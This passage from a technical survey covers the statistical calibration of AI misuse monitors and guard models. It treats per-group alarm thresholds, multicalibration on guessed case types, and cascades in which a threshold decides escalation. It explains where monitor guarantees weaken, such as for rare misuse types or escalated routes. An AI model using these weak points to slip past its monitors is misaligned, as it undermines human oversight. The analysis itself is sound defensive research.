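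The pooled threshold's coverage was also too low for patients with more severe dementia, at 87.5%, because their forecast errors were larger than other people's. A separate threshold reduced coverage further, to 72.5%, because it was based on so few cases. Zhong and colleagues then reused the data so that nearly every patient could be used for calibration, which raised the typical group from about 17 visits to about 78. With the extra cases, the separate threshold's coverage rose to 95.0% while the pooled threshold's fell to 85.0%, so these patients needed both their own threshold and enough cases to set it.

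If more cases aren't available, a developer can use data from larger groups to help set the thresholds for small ones. In the survey study, the researchers moved each group's threshold part of the way towards the pooled one, with the largest moves for small groups. The gap for XGBoost was then 13.3 points, slightly below the 13.5 with one threshold, but this method has no formal guarantee.

Ding and colleagues instead pool types whose scores have similar distributions. If the distributions within a pool are identical, the pool's guarantee holds for each type in it. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands because all three are high-risk, but the three types' scores may still have different distributions. Before relying on the shared threshold, a developer would have to compare the scores of violated credentials with those of violated targets and commands, which is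 also difficult because credentials are rare.

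## Calibrating across groups whose membership is guessed

A tool's description usually shows which arguments are recipients and which are message text. The type of a request or conversation is harder to determine. A developer may have thousands of cases that reviewers labelled harmful or harmless, but only a router's guess about which were coding requests. The router's label is then a proxy for the true type, and cases with the same label form a proxy group.

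Bharti and colleagues study the same problem in predictions about people, where race or sex is often missing from the data. They show how to recalibrate a score on proxy groups and how miscalibrated it can still be for the true groups. Their method needs one sample of cases with known outcomes and another with known groups, but no single case needs both labels. They use the second sample to estimate the proxy's error rate, the share of all cases where the proxy and the true group label disagree.

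### Correcting one group and score level at a time

Bharti and colleagues take the multicalibration algorithm from a 2022 textbook by Aaron Roth. Applied to a monitor, it starts with the monitor's existing score, a collection of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$.

1. Round every score to a grid of about $1/\alpha$ values between 0 and 1.
2. For every group and score level, find the gap $\Delta$ between the observed harm rate and the score. Multiply $\Delta^2$ by $p$, the share of all cases that are in the group and have that score.
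3. Add up $p\Delta^2$ over the score levels of each group. Stop if no group's total exceeds $\alpha$.
4. Otherwise, find the group and score level with the largest $p\Delta^2$, and replace the score of those cases with their observed harm rate, rounded to the grid.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are in the proxy group for coding and have a score of 0.2, and 40 of those 100 are harmful. Then $p$ is 0.01, $\Delta$ is 0.2 and $p\Delta^2$ is 0.0004. If no other combination has a larger value, the algorithm changes these 100 scores to 0.4. Some of the cases may also belong to the payments group, where the change could create a new error, so the algorithm checks every group again.

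The process must end because each correction, before rounding, lowers the score's mean squared error by exactly $p\Delta^2$, and that error can't fall below zero. The algorithm stops in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, and the calibration error in each group is then at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$. Guaranteeing a calibration error of at most 0.1 therefore requires a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.01$, for which the limit is 40,000 rounds.

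Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm also lowered the squared error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that multicalibration is therefore compatible with accuracy, provided the developer accepts a more complex predictor. With rounding, the guarantee is slightly weaker because it allows the squared error to rise by about $\alpha$ if the algorithm makes only one correction.

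### From the proxy group to the true group

Let $f$ be the score and let $Y$ be 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. Let $g$ be 1 if a case truly belongs to the group, and $\hat g$ be 1 if the proxy places it there. Bharti and colleagues define a group's calibration error as

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g\,(f-Y)\mid f=v\,]\,\big|\Big].$$

The average runs over all cases, and those outside the group count as zero. They prove that

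$$\mathrm{ECE}(f,g)\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}(f,\hat g)+\min\!\Big(\mathrm{err},\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}\times\mathrm{err}}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the proxy's error rate and $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the score's mean squared error. A developer can calculate everything on the right-hand side without knowing the true group of any case in the outcome sample.

To prove this, compare the two groups at one score level. Cases where the two labels agree contribute equally to both errors and cancel out. Only the cases where the labels disagree remain, and each contributes at most $|f-Y|$. Averaging over the score levels gives

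$$\mathrm{ECE}(f,g)-\mathrm{ECE}(f,\hat g)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|g-\hat g|\cdot|f-Y|\,\big].$$

Since $|f-Y|$ is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most $\mathrm{err}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a second upper bound, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(g-\hat g)^2]\times\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2]} = \sqrt{\mathrm{err}\times\mathrm{MSE}}$. Both bounds hold, so the developer can use the smaller one. The second is smaller when the score's mean squared error is below the proxy's error rate.

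The proof doesn't depend on which cases the proxy gets wrong, so the bound still holds when routing errors are correlated with harm. But the bound can be much higher than the true calibration error. In the two-type example, the router's error rate at the original mix is 6%. A map fitted to each route has no calibration error on the proxy groups, and its squared error among high-scoring cases is about 0.092. The bound for coding is therefore 0.06, while the true calibration error is 0.018.

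### Experiments with hidden attributes

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on census records of about 200,000 Californians and on 127,118 chest X-rays. They hid race, sex or both from the predictor and trained proxies to guess them. The table shows the results for decision trees. A certified error is the highest value of the bound over all groups.

| Prediction | Hidden attribute | Highest proxy error rate | Certified error before | Certified error after |
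|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 12.2% (white women) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 7.9% (women) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 9.2% (white patients) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Other features revealed much of the hidden information. For example, the insurance data recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year, which helped the proxy identify women. The researchers had the true attributes, so they could check that the true errors were below the bounds.

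In all three tests, the certified error after correction is only 0.01 to 0.04 above the highest proxy error rate. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the proxy, and correcting the score further would help little. A developer in this position would need a more accurate router, or a detector with a squared error well below the router's error rate.

The gains were also limited to decision trees, which were badly calibrated to begin with. Logistic regression and random forests on the census data were already well calibrated on both the proxy and the true groups, so correcting them brought no benefit. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network had certified errors of 0.11 and 0.12 without correction, of which only about 0.03 was calibration error on the proxy groups.

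Improvement is not guaranteed in advance either. Bharti and colleagues prove that the certified error cannot rise if the squared error does not increase and the corrected score's calibration error on its worst proxy group is smaller than the original score's on its best. The second condition is hard to meet when some groups are well calibrated from the start.

Multiaccuracy is a weaker property that requires a small average error in each group, but not at each score level within the group. A developer can achieve it with a single linear regression on the group labels. All the tested models already had it, including the badly calibrated decision trees, so a check of average errors alone would have missed the trees' poor calibration.

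### Why the bound says little about rare types

As with a pooled guarantee, the developer has to divide the bound by a type's share of traffic to limit the average error within that type. Suppose that the router's error rate for a type is 0.01, the score's squared error is 0.0025, and the developer has removed all calibration error on the proxy group. The bound is then

$$\min\!\big(0.01,\ \sqrt{0.0025\times0.01}\big)=0.005.$$

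If a case type makes up 2% of traffic, a bound of 0.005 on error weighted by traffic share allows an average error of 0.005/0.02 = 0.25 within that type. Cases scored 0.1 could then be harmful 35% of the time. The same bound limits the average error to 0.01 for a type with half the traffic, but for a type with 0.5% of the traffic the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

An error of 0.25 is possible with these figures. Suppose the router finds half of the type's cases and misses the other half, and the missed cases make up 1% of all traffic. The missed cases are all harmful but score 0.5, and the detector scores every other case perfectly. The squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and the proxy group has no calibration error. But half of the type's cases score 0.5 too low, so the average error within the type is 0.25.

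$\mathrm{err}$ and $\mathrm{MSE}$ are also easy to keep small when types and harm are rare. If a type makes up 1% of the traffic, a router that never assigns cases to it has an error rate of 1% for that type. If 0.25% of cases are harmful, a monitor that gives every case a score of 0.0025 has an $\mathrm{MSE}$ of about 0.0025. In the income data, the proxy for American Indians had an error rate of 0.7%. A proxy that identified no members would have the same error rate if the group made up 0.7% of the sample. Developers therefore need to know what share of a type's cases the router finds, as well as its overall error rate.

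If a mix shift makes a type's share of traffic smaller than the router's error rate, the bound no longer limits the average error within that type. In the two-type example, when coding falls from 20% to 5% of traffic, the router's error rate falls only from 6% to 5.25%, which is larger than coding's share.

### Groups based on a model's written reasoning

Guessed groups can also improve a score when nobody needs a guarantee for the groups themselves. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) group cases by traits of a model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or corrects itself. A second language model reads the reasoning and answers a yes-or-no question about each trait. The correction algorithm then runs on these groups and on groups based on topic.

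Traits can reveal errors that cancel out within a topic. In one test, the score was the estimated probability that the language model Qwen3-8B had answered an exam question correctly. Among computer-security answers that scored between 70% and 80% after calibration by topic, the average score was 76.1% and the model was right 74.7% of the time. But it was right only 50.0% of the time when its reasoning had seriously considered several answers, and 90.6% of the time otherwise, even though the two sets of answers had almost the same average score.

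Fedorova and colleagues applied the method to safety judgements using BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether each response was safe, and a separate call produced a probability. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, saw only the reasoning and answered ten general questions about it. In a second version, it also answered five questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause harm. The researchers used 4,680 of the 15,461 examples for evaluation.

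The table gives the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome) and the calibration error by topic, which is an average of squared gaps. Lower is better in every column.

| Groups used for calibration | Brier score | Mean-topic error | Worst-topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Ten traits | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.214 |
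| Topics and ten traits | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Fifteen traits | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.177 |
| Topics and fifteen traits | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

Calibrating by topic produced most of the improvement. Adding all fifteen traits lowered the Brier score by another 5% and left the mean-topic error almost unchanged, but raised the worst-topic error from 0.068 to 0.106. The square roots of those two errors give typical gaps of about 26 and 33 percentage points between the score and the observed rate.

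The increase could be chance, since the two worst-topic errors have standard errors of 0.017 and 0.023. Small topics also look less well calibrated than they are. A topic with 47 test cases (1% of the total) spread over ten score ranges would show an error of about 0.02 even if its scores were perfectly calibrated. Still, an operator who needs reliable scores on every topic has no reason from these results to prefer fifteen traits to ten.

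Fedorova and colleagues show with a small example that extra groups can make a score worse. Three equally common cases have true risks of 100%, 0% and 60%, and scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two cases, the algorithm corrects both, and the scores become 1, 0 and 0.2. If there is also a group that contains all three, the largest available correction raises the first and third cases together from 0.2 to 0.8, their average risk. All three cases then have the same score, their errors partly cancel, and with a tolerance of 0.2 the algorithm stops. The average squared gap between score and true risk is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

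The trait labels do not have to be accurate, as long as they are related to the score's errors. For answers to the MMLU exam questions, calibrating by topic alone gave a Brier score of 0.127. Adding traits lowered it to 0.112 with labels from Gemma4-31B, 0.121 when Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning, and 0.124 with labels from the smaller Qwen3-4B. Simple text features, such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps", lowered it to 0.118. These features may appeal to operators, since Gemma4-31B has about four times as many parameters as the model whose reasoning it labels.

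Accuracy matters more for the topic groups, where a developer might want a guarantee. The researchers also guessed these groups, by clustering the questions or requests by meaning. MMLU labels each question with its true subject, so the clusters can be checked against those labels. The chemistry cluster contained 62 of 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of 31 college ones. A developer without true labels could not make this check.

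The method also depends on labelled cases that resemble future ones. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Calibrating the score on PopQA by topic and trait and then applying it to MMLU gave a Brier score of 0.269, worse than the original score's 0.233.

### Alarm thresholds with fractional membership

To control false alarms, a developer can use the router's uncertainty directly. If the router gives a case a 70% chance of being coding and a 30% chance of being chat, the case can count as 0.7 of a coding case and 0.3 of a chat case. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* uses this fractional membership to set thresholds.

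For a monitor, the developer would fit one number $\beta_G$ for each type $G$ on cases that reviewers judged harmless. The alarm threshold for a case with features $x$ is then

$$q(x)=\sum_G \beta_G\,P(G\mid x).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.8 for coding and 0.4 for chat, the case above has a threshold of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The values of $\beta$ come from quantile regression, which penalises a threshold for its distance from each calibration score. With a false alarm target of 5%, the penalty is 0.95 times the distance when the score is above the threshold and 0.05 times when it is below. For a single group, the best threshold is the 95th percentile of the harmless scores. If the memberships are all 0 or 1 and the groups don't overlap, the method fits a separate percentile for each group, as Mondrian calibration does.

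This can control the false alarm rate in a type that nobody observes because of the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\text{case in }G\}\,\mathbf 1\{\text{alarm}\}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[P(G\mid x)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{alarm}\}\big].$$

The left-hand side counts false alarms in the true type, and the right-hand side uses only membership probabilities. Quantile regression sets the thresholds so that, for every type at once, the right-hand side is close to 5% of the type's total membership.

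The identity requires the membership probabilities to be correct among harmless cases and to take account of everything that affects the detector's score. Suppose the developer knows only that half of the cases on a route are coding, and gives every case a 0.5 probability of being coding. If the coding cases have higher scores than the chat cases, they will trigger more than half of the route's false alarms, and the identity fails. Basing the probabilities on the full features avoids this, and so does basing them on the detector's output, provided they are accurate for each output value. The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so a change in the mix of cases can invalidate the probabilities even if the detector stays the same.

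The resulting guarantee, unlike the proxy-group bound, applies within each type, but its error term grows as the type gets rarer. For a type with share $\pi_G$ and $n$ calibration cases in total, one part of the error term is

$$\frac{1}{\pi_G}\,\max(\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With a target of $\varepsilon=5\%$ and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), limiting this part to five percentage points takes about 79,000 cases for a type with 20% of the traffic and 7.9 million for a type with 2%. If the developer knew the true types, the rare type would need only the minimum of 59 harmless cases given earlier.

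The method did much better in experiments than these worst-case numbers suggest, even though a classifier had to estimate the membership probabilities. In one test, the task was to predict incomes in 31 US states with the state hidden, using 4,000 calibration cases per state. Fractional membership kept coverage closer to the target on average than the other methods. In another test, the task was to detect toxic comments in 16 overlapping groups. Fractional membership did best once there were more than about 500 calibration cases per group, but with 250, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments worked better. In both tests, the researchers trained the membership classifier on data with true group labels, so a monitor's developer would still need reviewers to label some cases by type.

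A developer can also let the data define the groups. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) groups cases by the similarity of a model's internal representations. It fits a score map for each cluster and pulls each map towards a single global one, so that small clusters don't produce extreme corrections. It then averages the maps for each case, weighting them by how close the case is to each cluster. On six tabular datasets and several image and text datasets, the method matched or improved on strong global maps, with the clearest gains on tabular data. Monitors that already read activations could form such clusters without running another model. But Lavi and colleagues claim no multicalibration guarantee, and a cluster may not correspond to any type that an operator cares about. For example, payment actions could be split among several clusters made up mostly of other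 cases.

### Whether the correction is worth the data

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, question whether developers need a separate correction step. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and language data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. The correction needs labelled cases that could otherwise have been used for training, so they made the comparison fair by training the uncorrected models on those cases as well.

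On tabular data, multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration error for simple neural networks. Models with good overall calibration tended to be well calibrated within groups too. When a model did need correcting, two standard methods sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function. Neither uses group membership or has settings to tune, whereas the multicalibration algorithms were sensitive to their settings and could overfit. In theory, the number of cases that the original multicalibration algorithm needs grows as $1/\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error, so halving $\alpha$ takes 16 times as much data.

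Bharti and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since only their decision trees benefited. But Hansen and colleagues also found that the correction can help models with poor initial calibration, as well as large vision and language models. Guard models often fit both descriptions. Since simple rescaling helped the guards that Liu and colleagues tested, a developer could try that first and then check each case type for remaining errors.

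In reply to such doubts, *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The paper attributes the limited use of multicalibration in industry to three problems: developers have to define the groups by hand, the algorithms scale poorly, and the corrections can make predictions worse. The method needs only a list of features. It trains decision trees on these features and the current score to correct that score, and repeats this for several rounds. It stops when another round would increase the error on held-out cases, and leaves the score unchanged if the first round would do so.

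In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On another platform with more than 120 models, it reduced log loss, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities, for 88.7% of them and calibration error for 86.0%. These results are evidence that the correction does not harm overall performance, but they do not show how well the scores work for the worst group, and they come from a company with very large datasets.

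MCGrad would be slow to correct a monitor when harm is rare. To avoid overfitting, it requires a minimum amount of information before it treats a set of cases separately, and a case with score $f$ contributes only $f(1-f)$ to that total. A thousand cases with a score of 0.002 therefore count about as much as eight cases with a score of 0.5. This requirement prevents MCGrad from adjusting tiny probabilities on little evidence, but it could leave the monitor's scores for a rare type of misuse uncorrected for a long time.

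Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) offer a theoretical reply in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. They trace part of the difficulty to the repeated rounding of scores. The standard algorithm treats every score level separately, so each level needs enough cases, and a poorly chosen grid of levels can cause errors that build up over training rounds. Their version of the approach behind MCGrad rounds the scores only once, at the end, so a developer can choose the grid after training. They prove that it achieves multicalibration for every group in the chosen collection if the models it trains in each round are flexible enough.

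More flexible models still need more cases to train. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon report that, for a calibration error of $\varepsilon$, the best possible methods need a number of cases that grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$. Standard boosting algorithms need at least $1/\varepsilon^4$, and their own method does not necessarily improve on that rate. Calibrating rare types takes especially large amounts of data because $\varepsilon$, like the proxy-group bound, is an average over all traffic. For a type with 2% of the traffic, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows an average error of 0.5 within the type. Reducing that error to 0.05 requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, which takes 1,000 times as much data at the best rate and 10,000 times as much at the standard one.

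If only one rare type matters, direct review takes less work. Reviewers could estimate that type's average harm rate to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, from 400 randomly chosen cases of that type. They would have to check the type of about 20,000 random cases to find those 400 without relying on the router.

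## When the calibrated threshold also decides the route

So far, the router has sorted cases before any calibrated threshold was applied. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute scores every case, and the threshold on its score decides which cases go to a second detector that uses more. A developer who fits that threshold on calibration data is therefore also choosing which cases the second detector receives.

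Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases score above 0.8 on the first detector, and 10 of those are harmful. Another 80 score between 0.5 and 0.8, and 8 of those are harmful. With an escalation threshold of 0.8, half the cases that reach the second detector are harmful. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the second detector receives 100 cases, of which 18% are harmful. A score map fitted to the original 20 is now wrong, although neither the traffic nor the detectors have changed.

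*Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026) studies this circularity in classifiers that start with only some of their inputs and can acquire more, such as a reading from a second sensor. Once a classifier stops acquiring inputs, it either answers or declines. The inputs it has by then define the case's route, and the aim is to limit the error rate on each route separately.

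### A route with zero coverage

Baghi's counterexample uses conformal answer sets. Each answer gets a score, with higher scores meaning a poorer fit, and the system lists every answer that scores at or below a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of cases whose list contains the true answer. Suppose the true answers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%, $\tau$ is the 90th smallest score, or about 0.9.

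Now let a router send every case whose true answer scores above $\tau$ to a group $S$, and let $S$ use the same threshold for its answer sets. Coverage in $S$ is then

$$\Pr(s\le\tau\mid s>\tau)=0.$$

Every case in $S$ is there because its score is too high for the answer set, so none of them is covered. Overall coverage is still 90% because all the other cases are covered. A monitor would have the same problem if it escalated the highest-scoring 5% of harmless cases and then applied the same score and threshold to them. Its false alarm rate would be 5% overall and 100% on the escalated route.

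The example proves that a guarantee for groups fixed in advance does not necessarily hold for groups that the calibration data define. It does not prove that every router of this kind is unsafe, and Baghi notes that a guarantee may still hold if something limits how strongly the routing depends on the calibration sample.

This example is easy to repair. Nine of the 99 calibration scores lie above $\tau$, and the developer can set a new threshold for $S$ at the highest of them. A new case in $S$ is equally likely to take any of ten ranks, and only the top one is uncovered, so coverage in $S$ is 90%. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for sequences of thresholds in which each stage keeps only the cases that passed the previous one. The developer can reuse calibration cases if they fix the scores beforehand and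 drop the case that set each threshold.

If that case stays in the sample, the guarantee can fail slightly. In one example with 40 calibration cases and two stages that should each keep half, 10/41 of new cases (24.4%) pass both stages instead of the intended 25%. The shortfall can be much larger if the developer also refits the second score on the reused cases, because the new score may fit those cases better than future ones. Yang and colleagues therefore use fresh calibration cases at each stage.

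### How large the loss was in practice

Baghi measured the effect on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of video clips with text, audio and images. One version of the system stopped acquiring inputs once the calibrated answer set contained only one answer, so the threshold helped decide the route. Its coverage was 88.8%, below the 90% target, compared with 90.1% for a version whose router did not use the threshold.

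Coverage fell much further on synthetic data, where Baghi could control how often the model was confidently wrong because inputs were missing. Coverage was 84% when this happened in 10% of cases, 64% at 30%, and 45% at 50%, where the worst route had almost no coverage. The router that did not use the threshold stayed at 90% throughout. A real system would have to be confidently wrong on half its cases to fall to 45%, so that figure is a poor guide to what a developer should expect.

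### A router that never reads the threshold

The simpler remedy is to keep the calibrated threshold out of the router. Baghi's method, RouteCert, fills in the missing inputs many times with plausible values and checks which answers a reference model gives. If the answers differ, it acquires more inputs until only one answer remains, no input within the remaining budget would help, or the budget runs out. It uses a threshold only after it has stopped acquiring inputs. The developer sends every calibration case through the same process, so the routes are fixed before calibration and Mondrian calibration works as usual.

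Such a router may still use a threshold if it comes from other data. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) combined four image classifiers in *SAGE-CP*. Their system stopped after one classifier if its two most likely answers differed enough in probability, and otherwise used more. They set the required difference on development data and froze it before calibrating each route.

Across ten datasets with a 90% coverage target, using one threshold for both routes gave 90.0% coverage overall but an average of only 62.3% on the worse route. Separate thresholds raised that average to 88.7% without running any more classifiers, but the average answer set grew from 1.9 to 2.2 labels. With a separate route for each number of classifiers consulted, 27 of 50 splits had a route with fewer than nine calibration cases, which is too few for any finite threshold.

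RouteCert uses a split-sample rule to limit the error rate among the cases a system answers, which is different from coverage. The developer randomly halves each route's calibration cases and chooses a confidence cutoff on one half by any method. The developer then tests this cutoff once on the other half, using the same binomial sum that set Gao's thresholds. The cutoff passes if, at a true error rate equal to the cap $\alpha$, the probability of seeing that few errors or fewer is at most $\delta$. Under this exact test, known as Clopper–Pearson, a cutoff whose true error rate exceeds $\alpha$ has at most a $\delta$ chance of passing. If the cutoff fails, the system declines every case on that route.

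With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, a route needs the minimum of 22 error-free cases given earlier, or 38 cases with one error. A monitor would need many more. To certify that at most 0.1% of the cases it clears on a route are harmful, a developer would need reviewers to check 2,302 cleared cases and find none harmful.

### Testing whole policies instead of thresholds

Under the split-sample rule, the router still can't use the cutoffs being certified. Baghi's other remedy removes this restriction by testing complete policies. Each policy specifies what to buy, when to stop and when to answer, and the developer must list them all before looking at the calibration data. For example, three policies might require a confidence of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 before answering. If a case reaches 0.72 after one purchase, the first two policies answer it and the third keeps buying.

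The developer runs the calibration cases through every policy and tests the error rate on each route it creates. A correction for multiple tests ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy-route pair that passes has an error rate within the cap. The developer can then choose any policy, even using the same data, and let it answer on the routes where it passed. Moving the cutoff still changes the population on each route, but the developer has already tested each policy on the population it produces.

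The correction requires more data. With 20 policies and 8 routes there are 160 tests, so a route without errors needs 71 answered cases to pass instead of 22. A developer can reduce the 71 to 42 by ordering the policies on separate data, testing them in that order on each route and stopping at the first failure. A route can then be falsely certified only if the first bad policy in the order passes its test, so the developer has to correct only for the number of routes.

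If a route fails its test, the policy must decline that route's cases rather than send them to another route. Suppose an early route receives 100 cases that the system gets wrong, and a later route receives 300 that it gets right, so only the later route passes. If the developer then redirects the 100 cases to the later route and the system still gets them wrong, that route's error rate rises from 0% to 25%. The tests could not have detected this, because the tested policy never sent those cases there. The original list of policies to test can include ones that redirect cases, but with 8 routes, each route then needs up to 53 more error-free cases.

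### Results on benchmarks and heart recordings

Baghi compared a single cutoff for all routes with a separate cutoff for each on three datasets: CMU-MOSEI, IEMOCAP (recorded conversations) and MHEALTH (body sensors). The cap was 10%. Each cell gives the share of cases answered, followed by the error rate on the worst route.

| Dataset | One pooled test | A separate test per route | All routes guaranteed jointly |
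|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 34.2%, 14.5% | 35.0%, 3.4% | 30.5%, 2.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 18.9%, 6.4% | 20.3%, 0.4% | 18.8%, 0.0% |
| MHEALTH | 37.4%, 12.3% | 36.2%, 0.9% | 1.4%, 0.2% |

Testing each route separately brought the worst route well under the cap, with little change in the share of cases answered. A joint guarantee was practical on the two datasets with enough cases per route, but on MHEALTH it made the system decline almost every case.

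An "error" here is a disagreement with a reference model that sees all the inputs. That model was right only about 50% of the time on CMU-MOSEI and 60% on IEMOCAP, so the low error rates mean that extra inputs would rarely have changed the answer, not that the answer was correct. When Baghi calibrated on true labels instead, the system answered no cases on either dataset. On a five-sensor version of MHEALTH, where the reference model was 97% accurate, it answered 46.7% of cases with a 1.0% error rate. If a monitor were calibrated on a stronger model's verdicts, its error rate would likewise measure agreement with that model rather than correctness.

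In another experiment, the router used cutoffs fitted on the same calibration data. When Baghi chose the cutoffs by their observed error rates alone, at least one route exceeded the cap in all 50 random splits of every dataset. With an exact test but no correction for multiple tests, this happened in 12% of splits on CMU-MOSEI and IEMOCAP and 2% on MHEALTH. It never happened with joint tests. Even with the router that didn't use cutoffs, some route exceeded the cap in 8% of splits on CMU-MOSEI and 4% on IEMOCAP, though in none on MHEALTH, because each route's separate guarantee can fail 10% of the time. Using the cutoffs to choose routes therefore seems to have added few violations here, and most came from skipping the statistical test.

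The electrocardiogram (ECG) experiment used PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings. The system predicted whether a cardiologist had labelled a recording as showing a heart attack. It started with one lead and could add a second, then use all eight independent signals. Baghi set the confidence threshold on one group of patients, certified the three stages on another 1,942 and tested the system on 1,904 more. It gave an answer for 71.2% of the test patients and disagreed with the cardiologist on 7.4% of those. Its cost was 48.8% of the cost of using the full recording for everyone. These costs were assigned values, and the leads had all been recorded together, so the experiment didn't save any actual time or money.

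All three stages met the 10% cap on disagreement, but the system did badly on heart attack patients, who mattered most. It answered 53.5% of them and misclassified a third of those. It answered 76.7% of the other patients and misclassified 1.5% of those. Roughly a quarter of the test patients had the heart attack label. If only 1% had, the same rates would have put overall disagreement at 1.7%, far below the cap, even though a third of the answered heart attack cases would still have been misclassified. A monitor that limits only its overall error rate on each route could miss rare misuse in the same way.

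The ECG data showed no danger from routing patients with the same data that certified the router. With this overlap, the system answered fewer patients (57.6%) and only two stages passed, but its error rate was 6.6%.

### Guarantees for the average routed input

In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) also let a calibrated threshold decide the route. Their gate predicts from the input whether a simple decision tree can replace a much larger model, before either one runs. They choose the gate's threshold so that, with 90% confidence, the tree loses more accuracy than the developer tolerates on at most a share $\alpha$ of the inputs sent to it.

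Uddin and colleagues test each threshold on the inputs it would route, so the tested population changes with the threshold, as in Baghi's policy tests. But the guarantee applies to all routed inputs taken together, and they acknowledge that some subgroups may exceed the limit.

The comparison method shows that a guarantee for all inputs can fail badly on the routed ones. It predicts an upper limit on the accuracy loss from using the simple model, which holds for 80% of all inputs, and uses that model when the limit is tolerable. This favours inputs whose predicted limit is too low. More than 20% of the routed inputs had an excessive loss in 57 of 102 combinations of dataset and tolerance. With a more flexible predictor, this happened more often, in 128 of 177 combinations. With the gate, it happened in 8 of 66.

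The gate's guarantee has a weakness, however, because its algorithm starts with the most permissive threshold, continues past failed tests and accepts the first threshold that passes. Each extra test is another chance to accept a bad threshold by luck. Uddin and colleagues argue that this needs no correction because the order is fixed, but that is true only if testing stops at the first failure, as in Baghi's sequence. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the gate exceeded its limit in 7 of 34 combinations (21%). Uddin and colleagues attribute this to small routed samples, and noise in the test sets may also have contributed.

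Some pooled guarantees survive the circularity because they cover a combined event, in which a decision is wrong and is not escalated. In *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026), a system calculates an interval for an unknown quantity and escalates the case if the interval leaves the decision in doubt. The combined event can happen only if the interval misses the true value, which it does in at most a share $\alpha$ of all cases. But if $\alpha$ is 5% and the system escalates 90% of cases, half of the decisions it keeps could be wrong.

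### Which monitor cascades have the same dependence

None of these experiments tested a misbehaviour monitor. The nearest evidence comes from *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), which studies a safety monitor whose probe passes some cases to an expert model. The researchers required an accuracy of 78% or 80%, depending on the expert, with 90% confidence. Across 500 random splits, the cascade missed its target in 4.2% to 6.4% of cases when they tested candidate thresholds formally, compared with 41.2% to 47.2% when they chose thresholds by observed error alone. This supports formal testing for monitors, but the target applies to the whole cascade, not each route.

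A monitor has Baghi's problem if its developer uses the same cases to choose the escalation threshold and calibrate the next stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, uses two thresholds on a probe's score to decide which cases reach a language model, so the language model's error rates depend on those thresholds. A developer can avoid the circularity by fixing the thresholds on separate data and then sending new calibration cases through the whole cascade.

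When the escalation rule is tied to the alarm threshold, it is easy to overlook that recalibrating the threshold also changes which cases are escalated. The guard pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) escalates cases that score within a fixed margin of the threshold. For toxic content, the best threshold and the margin were both 0.15, so the last stage received every case scoring between 0 and 0.30, which was most cases. If recalibration moved the threshold to 0.5, the last stage would instead receive cases scoring between 0.35 and 0.65, none of which it had received before.

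An alarm can also route cases. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate computers, which brings in a supervisor model when a certified alarm threshold is crossed. In a rerun of 70 failed tasks, the alarm called the supervisor in 38, and the system recovered 23 of the failures. The alarm's certificate does not limit the supervisor's errors on the runs it receives, so those errors need a separate test on runs that the deployed alarm selects.

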